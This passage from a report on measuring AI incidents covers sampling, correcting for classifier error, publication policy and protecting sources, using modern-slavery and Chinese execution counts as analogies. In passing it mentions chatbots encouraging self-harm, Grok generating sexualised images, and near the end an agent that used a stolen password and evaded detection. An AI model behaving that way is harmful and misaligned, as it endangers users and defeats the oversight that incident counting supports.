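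The most damaging evidence came from Silverman, one of the estimate's creators, who re-examined the data in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* and found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. Other ways of choosing a model might have selected one of them. The published range of 10,000 to 13,000 therefore understated the uncertainty that came from the choice of model.

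Reviewers writing in Policing Insight still consider the method one of the best available, along with carefully designed surveys. They also say Britain needs a new estimate because many more offences now qualify as modern slavery.

The dispute is a warning for anyone who obtains several lists of AI incidents. Police and charities record named people, but the same break-in may appear as one incident in one register and five in another. More lists will help only if researchers can match their entries, and they should try many statistical models before believing any one total.

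### Checking a random sample of records

A random sample avoids the problem of dependence, because chance decides which records people examine. The developer has to draw the sample or give an outside assessor enough access to do it. The sample must come from the complete set of records, because a sample of cases the company has already flagged would miss everything its monitors overlooked.

If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so 0.1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

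Among a billion records, a limit of 0.1% still allows for up to a million that involve an incident. Lowering that to a thousand would take a random sample of about three million records with no incidents in it. Random samples are therefore useful for common failures, such as an assistant deleting the wrong file, but almost useless for rare disasters.

Software can check far more records than people can, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real incidents that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless records that it correctly leaves alone. The counter can correct for both:

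True rate ≈ (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the software flags 60 of 20,000 records, or 0.3%, and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%. The formula gives 0.001 ÷ 0.798, or about 0.125%, so about 25 of the records describe real incidents. The software would catch 20 of these and wrongly flag about 40 harmless records, for a total of 60 flags.

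If the specificity is 99.7% instead, the software can be expected to wrongly flag 60 harmless records, and the estimate falls to zero. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to measure, determines whether there seem to be any incidents. At 99.6% the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible and suggests that the assumed specificity is too low or that the sample is unusual.

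It is better to have people read all 60 flagged records, because the estimate then no longer depends on the specificity. They can also read 3,000 of the other 19,940 records, chosen at random. If they confirm 20 incidents among the flagged records and find none among the 3,000, the limit on missed incidents would be about 0.1%, or 20 records. The sample of 20,000 would then contain between 20 and about 40 records of incidents.

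Developers often measure sensitivity with test cases they wrote themselves, which may be easier to spot than real incidents. If the software catches 80% of the test cases but only 40% of real incidents, the 20 confirmed records imply 50 in the sample instead of 25. Reading unflagged records is slower, but it tests the software on real incidents.

The number of records also differs from the number of incidents. An incident spread over 50 records has about a 39% chance of appearing in a 1% sample, while an incident with only one record has a 1% chance, so the sample will over-represent incidents with many records. Reviewers can correct this by counting only those incidents whose first record is in the sample, which gives every incident the same 1% chance of being counted. They would have to trace each case back to its beginning, which may require access to records outside the sample.

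### Published estimates of unreported AI incidents

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of all unreported AI incidents. The AI Incident Database (2026) states that its collection is always only a fraction of what happens, but gives no figure for the rest. Kumar and colleagues point to a similar limit in aviation, where NASA collects voluntary reports of safety problems but warns that they cannot show how often the problems occur. Estimates do exist for particular kinds of AI harm.

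The most detailed estimates come from Mengesha and colleagues. They estimated that American users had 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

The estimate started from OpenAI's statement that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to all the main chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The assumed share of bad responses, based on OpenAI's test results, was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

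The 60% is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from tests on conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. Chatbots probably respond better in ordinary cases, which would make the totals too high. The estimate also assumes users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's users, and it may count a conversation more than once if it lasts for weeks. The figures are evidence that a serious problem is far more common than news reports suggest, but most of these conversations are only hazards and do not belong in a count of incidents.

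Mengesha and colleagues' figures for investment scams that use deepfakes (fake video, images or voices made with AI) are less reliable. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with deepfakes. Older research found that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 on that basis gives around 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

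That multiplier comes from surveys of mass-market fraud conducted between 2005 and 2017, where many victims presumably lose too little to bother complaining. Those who complained about the cryptocurrency scams in 2025 had lost an average of about $117,000. People who lose that much are probably more likely to complain, so a multiplier of 20 seems too high.

The number of scams that used AI is also uncertain. Only about 4,400 of the 73,000 investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. Multiplying that number by 20 gives 88,000 victims, about one fourteenth of the larger figure. Many victims would not have recognised a deepfake, so 88,000 could easily be too low. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the data were not enough to determine whether these scams were becoming more harmful per person exposed.

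Some published percentages look like disclosure shares but can't be used to estimate unreported incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies had reported 33 of 1,901 AI incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings to American investors. All 1,901 came from public registers, so dividing 33 by 1.7% only gives back that total and can't show how many incidents were never public. A company may also describe an incident on its website but leave it out of its investor filings.

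HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, says that 45% of organisations chose not to report an AI-related security breach because they feared for their reputation. The figure counts organisations, not breaches, so it can't be used to calculate the share of breaches that are disclosed. An organisation that reported nine breaches and hid a tenth could be among the 45%. HiddenLayer also benefits if its customers think breaches are common.

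Harms that leave public traces can sometimes be measured directly. TIME quotes an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. At that rate it would have produced about 160,000 a day, far more than any register could list one by one. The hourly rate describes the scale of the abuse much better than the single incident a register might record, but multiplying it by the hours in a year would overstate the annual total if the peak lasted only days.

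Self-driving cars offer a rare test of whether multiplying a register's figures would work, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The mandatory reports showed five lasting changes in the pattern of collisions, and the database showed only two of them.

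Applying a multiplier could not correct that record, because the database had no incidents in 57% of the months and the estimates for those months would stay at zero. Reports also arrived 170 days late on average, so the most recent months would look safer than they were.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, and they gave none for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Documented cases numbered only a handful a year, while federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over several years. State and local police run most of the searches that lead to arrests, and nobody systematically counts those searches.

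## Publishing the figures

Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate for wrongful arrests because their data were too poor. In 2009 Amnesty International went further and stopped publishing even its minimum count of executions in China. That count misled people even though every case in it may have been real.

### Why Amnesty stopped and Dui Hua continued

Amnesty International explains that the Chinese authorities had misrepresented its figures, although it had always warned that the numbers were far too low. It doesn't describe how, but Chinese officials kept claiming that executions were falling, and a falling count from a foreign critic would have supported that claim. Amnesty counted 1,770 executions in 2005 and 470 in 2007, a drop of 73%. Dui Hua's estimates for those years fell by 19%. In 2008 Amnesty's count rose to 1,718, while Dui Hua's estimate fell again.

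Amnesty International (2010) announced the change as a challenge to the Chinese government. Claudio Cordone, its interim head, asked why China wouldn't publish the number if executions really were falling.

Dropping the Chinese figures made Amnesty's world totals harder to compare. The total fell from 2,390 in 2008 to 714 in 2009, but the recorded number outside China rose from 672 to 712. (The 2009 total includes two as a placeholder for China.) Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2009* (2010) nevertheless states that there were fewer executions than the year before. Amnesty may have had another comparison in mind, but anyone who looked only at the two totals would mistake the missing Chinese figures for a fall in executions.

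Dui Hua kept publishing its figures. In Dui Hua (2011), John Kamm argued that China would abolish the death penalty sooner if officials and the public knew the full extent of its use. Figures from outside China can reach the Chinese public. In 2008 Xinhua, the official news agency, reported an unnamed human rights organisation's estimate of at least 8,000 executions a year.

Two Chinese law professors whose work Dui Hua has translated also want the number of executions published. Zhang Qianfan argued in a 2011 article that without it, people could only react emotionally to a few notorious cases. He Jiahong thinks publication would show how much progress China has made. Secrecy can therefore hurt an institution whose record is improving.

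Dui Hua also had a misleading minimum count. Its log of reported executions fell 35% in a year, from 700 to 452, although the research method had not changed. Dui Hua published the lower number but warned that executions had not necessarily declined, and it saw little reason to expect a real change of more than 10%. Publishing the number with a warning is more informative than publishing nothing, provided people who repeat the number also repeat the warning.

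Neither publishing estimates nor withholding them has persuaded China to release its execution figures. For AI incidents, publishing estimates seems better, because developers sometimes answer questions and the only other figures may be ones they select themselves. But if a count includes so few incidents that it mainly reflects press coverage, researchers can describe the cases without giving a total, as Amnesty now does for China.

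### How secrecy changes behaviour

Hiding a total also affects people who have no interest in statistics. *Body Count Politics*, which draws on 73 interviews, found that China's effort to hide the number of executions had obstructed unrelated legal reforms. Smith (2020) describes the problem in more detail in *The Contradictions of Chinese Capital Punishment*. If the Supreme People's Court does anything once for every death sentence, outsiders could count the records to get the secret number.

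The court had promised to put more of its decisions online. By May 2018 it had posted 674 documents from death penalty reviews, covering more than five years. That is fewer than the number of executions in any one of those years. The court left out the case numbers, which would have let readers spot missing decisions.

Secrecy about the number of executions also affected legal aid. Defendants facing a possible death sentence get a free lawyer at trial, but when Smith did this research they did not get one for the Supreme People's Court's final review. One judge explained that a record of lawyers' fees would reveal how many people were executed. Only 53 of the 573 published decisions that Smith examined mention a lawyer.

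Courts also had no duty to tell lawyers about their clients' executions until 2019. One Beijing lawyer flew to another province to see a client and learned at the jail that the man had died the day before. Another lawyer, who had more than 70 capital clients, believed judges withheld notices because lawyers might count them.

These explanations are partly guesswork, since the people Smith interviewed said they had no personal knowledge of how leaders made the policy. Courts might also stay silent before an execution for fear that a lawyer would start a media campaign, or that a prisoner who heard the news would commit suicide, but neither fear explains silence afterward.

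An AI developer that wanted to hide its total number of incidents could behave similarly. For example, managers might avoid notifying customers because the notices could be counted. This report has no evidence that a developer has done this, but an outside assessor could check whether the company told the customers named in its incident files.

Smith also warns that secrecy lets officials influence outside estimates. A well-placed informant could confidentially give a number slightly below the truth, or describe a steadier decline than the records show. Dui Hua's estimates are vulnerable to this because they rely on such informants. An estimate of AI incidents based on a hint from a friendly employee would be equally vulnerable.

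### Two developers with misleading counts

Suppose developer A has 100 incidents in a year and discloses 60 of them, while developer B has 300 and discloses 30. B appears to have half as many incidents as A, but actually has three times as many.

Outside research helps, but perhaps not enough. Suppose outsiders find 10% of each developer's incidents, regardless of whether the developer disclosed them.

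| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Disclosed by the developer | 60 | 30 |
| Found only by outsiders | 4 | 27 |
| Minimum count | 64 | 57 |

B still looks safer. Outsiders would have to find more than 13% of the undisclosed incidents before B's minimum count exceeded A's.

A ranking based on disclosures would also give A an incentive to disclose less. A could get below B's 30 by preventing more than half of its incidents, or it could do so immediately by cutting its disclosure share to 29%. A's managers might reasonably conclude that they had lost customers by being honest, and other developers would notice.

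Even the true totals would not show which developer is safer. If B's systems do ten times as much work as A's, B has fewer incidents for the same amount of work. But A's systems may do riskier work, so a fair comparison must cover similar tasks and account for how much the systems are used.

A rise in one developer's disclosed count is also ambiguous. Suppose a company detects 40 of its 100 incidents one year and discloses all 40. The next year it has 80 incidents but, with better monitoring, detects and discloses 60. Its disclosed count rises by 50% even though it had 20% fewer incidents.

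Counters should therefore avoid ranking developers by their totals. They can instead publish the share of incidents found by outsiders that the developer had also disclosed. In this example, A had disclosed 6 of 10 and B 3 of 30, which makes A look more open. Shares from such small samples are uncertain, but publishing them at least rewards disclosure.

### Rising counts in 2025 and 2026

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The United Nations University cites this 55% increase in arguing that trust in AI is not keeping pace with its abilities. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the increase to wider use of AI.

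Both interpretations could be right, but the two totals aren't enough to confirm either. Wider use would produce more incidents even if each system became somewhat safer. More journalists looking for AI stories, or a few more energetic contributors to the database, would also raise the count.

Reports of child sexual abuse material show even more clearly how readers can misread a published count. NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports, received 4,700 connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. The increase in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that people were using AI to make vastly more abuse images.

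Amazon had sent 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), every one concerned known images of real victims, which Amazon had found by automatically scanning AI training data. None of the material was AI-generated. Neither an earlier article in *The New York Times* nor a blog post by NCMEC had explained this.

Amazon removed the images before training its models, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), so these reports are not AI incidents in the sense used here. A company that never scanned its data would have reported nothing and looked better. But Amazon disclosed much less about where the images came from, information that could have helped police find victims. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the necessary information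 (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

The remaining 400,000 reports also need separating. NCMEC lists more than 12,000 about material in other companies' training data and more than 7,000 about users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse images. The second group is much closer to what most people mean by AI misuse, but it makes up less than 0.5% of the 1.5 million reports.

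### What an edition should contain

Each edition should begin with the definition of an incident, the period covered and the minimum count. It should then state how many reports were excluded and why, since a large number of unconfirmed reports may matter more than a small change in the count.

Any estimate should be a range, with the assumptions next to it. Dui Hua's statement on executions in 2013 is a good model because it included enough of the reasoning for readers to find the weak points.

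Changes in sources should be reported separately. Amnesty International warns that its yearly figures for death sentences are hard to compare because the available information changes. A count based on Chinese newspapers, for example, could fall just because of the drop in coverage that Smith and colleagues found. The best remedy is to publish a second count that uses only the sources available for the previous edition.

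The counter also needs a correction policy. In March 2012 Amnesty International reported no confirmed executions in Singapore for 2011, then learned that the authorities had reported four. An online correction is enough if it keeps the old figure visible and explains the change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database's totals for past years keep changing, so anyone who quotes a total should give the date they looked it up.

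Dui Hua's figures are hard to reconcile without such a record. In a 2011 statement, Dui Hua said it put executions at 8,000 in 2006, but its current table gives 7,000 for that year and 8,000 for 2005. It may have revised the estimate, or it may have been referring in 2011 to a figure published in 2006, and a dated note would have made clear which.

Finally, each developer should see its entry before publication and have perhaps two weeks to reply. It can correct facts and add a short statement, but it can't veto the entry. Amazon's explanation changed what its 380,000 reports meant, so it is worth asking even when a number seems clear. If a developer doesn't answer, the entry should record that.

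Here is a sample entry with invented numbers.

| Item | Developer C, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minimum count | 31 incidents: 19 disclosed by the developer, 12 found only by outsiders |
| Excluded reports | 14: eight unconfirmed, four out of scope, two too vague |
| Estimate | 38 to 95 incidents, assuming that the developer discloses 20% to 50%. It had disclosed eight of the 20 that outsiders found |
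| Changes in sources | Court filings are new and added five incidents. Without them the count would be 26, compared with 24 for the previous six months |
| Corrections | The previous count was 25. Two records turned out to describe the same event |
| Developer's reply | Accepts 27 incidents, disputes four, and declined to give its internal total |

Comparing 31 with the old figure of 25 gives an increase of 24%, but with the same sources and the correction, the increase is only 8%. The developer's refusal to give its internal total is also useful, because the next researcher will know what to ask for.

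### What to leave out

An entry can expose a source without naming anyone. If a monthly list grows from 30 incidents to 31, and the new one happened in a test that only three engineers attended, the developer knows whom to question. China's highest court hides case numbers so that outsiders can't work out a total. Anyone publishing a count of AI incidents has to prevent the same kind of deduction to protect sources.

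To protect a source, the counter can publish every six months instead of every month, give the quarter in which an incident happened instead of the date, and describe the source only as someone with direct knowledge. If that is still too risky, the counter can include the incident in the total without giving it its own entry, or hold it until it can be published with several others. The source should see the wording first, because she knows better than the counter which details would identify her.

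Dui Hua's account of its 2013 estimate included details about its unnamed official that make the estimate more believable but could also have helped Chinese investigators narrow their search for the official.

Users' privacy needs similar care. A chatbot conversation about suicide may identify someone through a town, an age and an unusual family event, even after the counter removes the name. Publishing an age range and the type of harm is usually enough. The counter should not quote the conversation without consent from the user, or from the family if the user has died.

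An entry can report that an agent used a stolen password without including details that would help imitators, such as where it found the password or how it avoided detection. If the weakness the agent exploited still exists, the counter should delay publishing the description until the developer has had time to fix it. Figures can also help criminals, since a fraudster might choose the developer whose monitoring misses the most incidents. That is a reason to give the developer a short, fixed period to improve its monitoring before the figures appear, but a delay without a deadline would let the developer suppress the figures.

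Every detail left out makes the count harder to check. An independent reviewer could read the full files in confidence and publish how many entries the evidence supports. If a source won't let even the reviewer see the evidence, whoever is counting should leave the incident out of the minimum and list it among the excluded reports.
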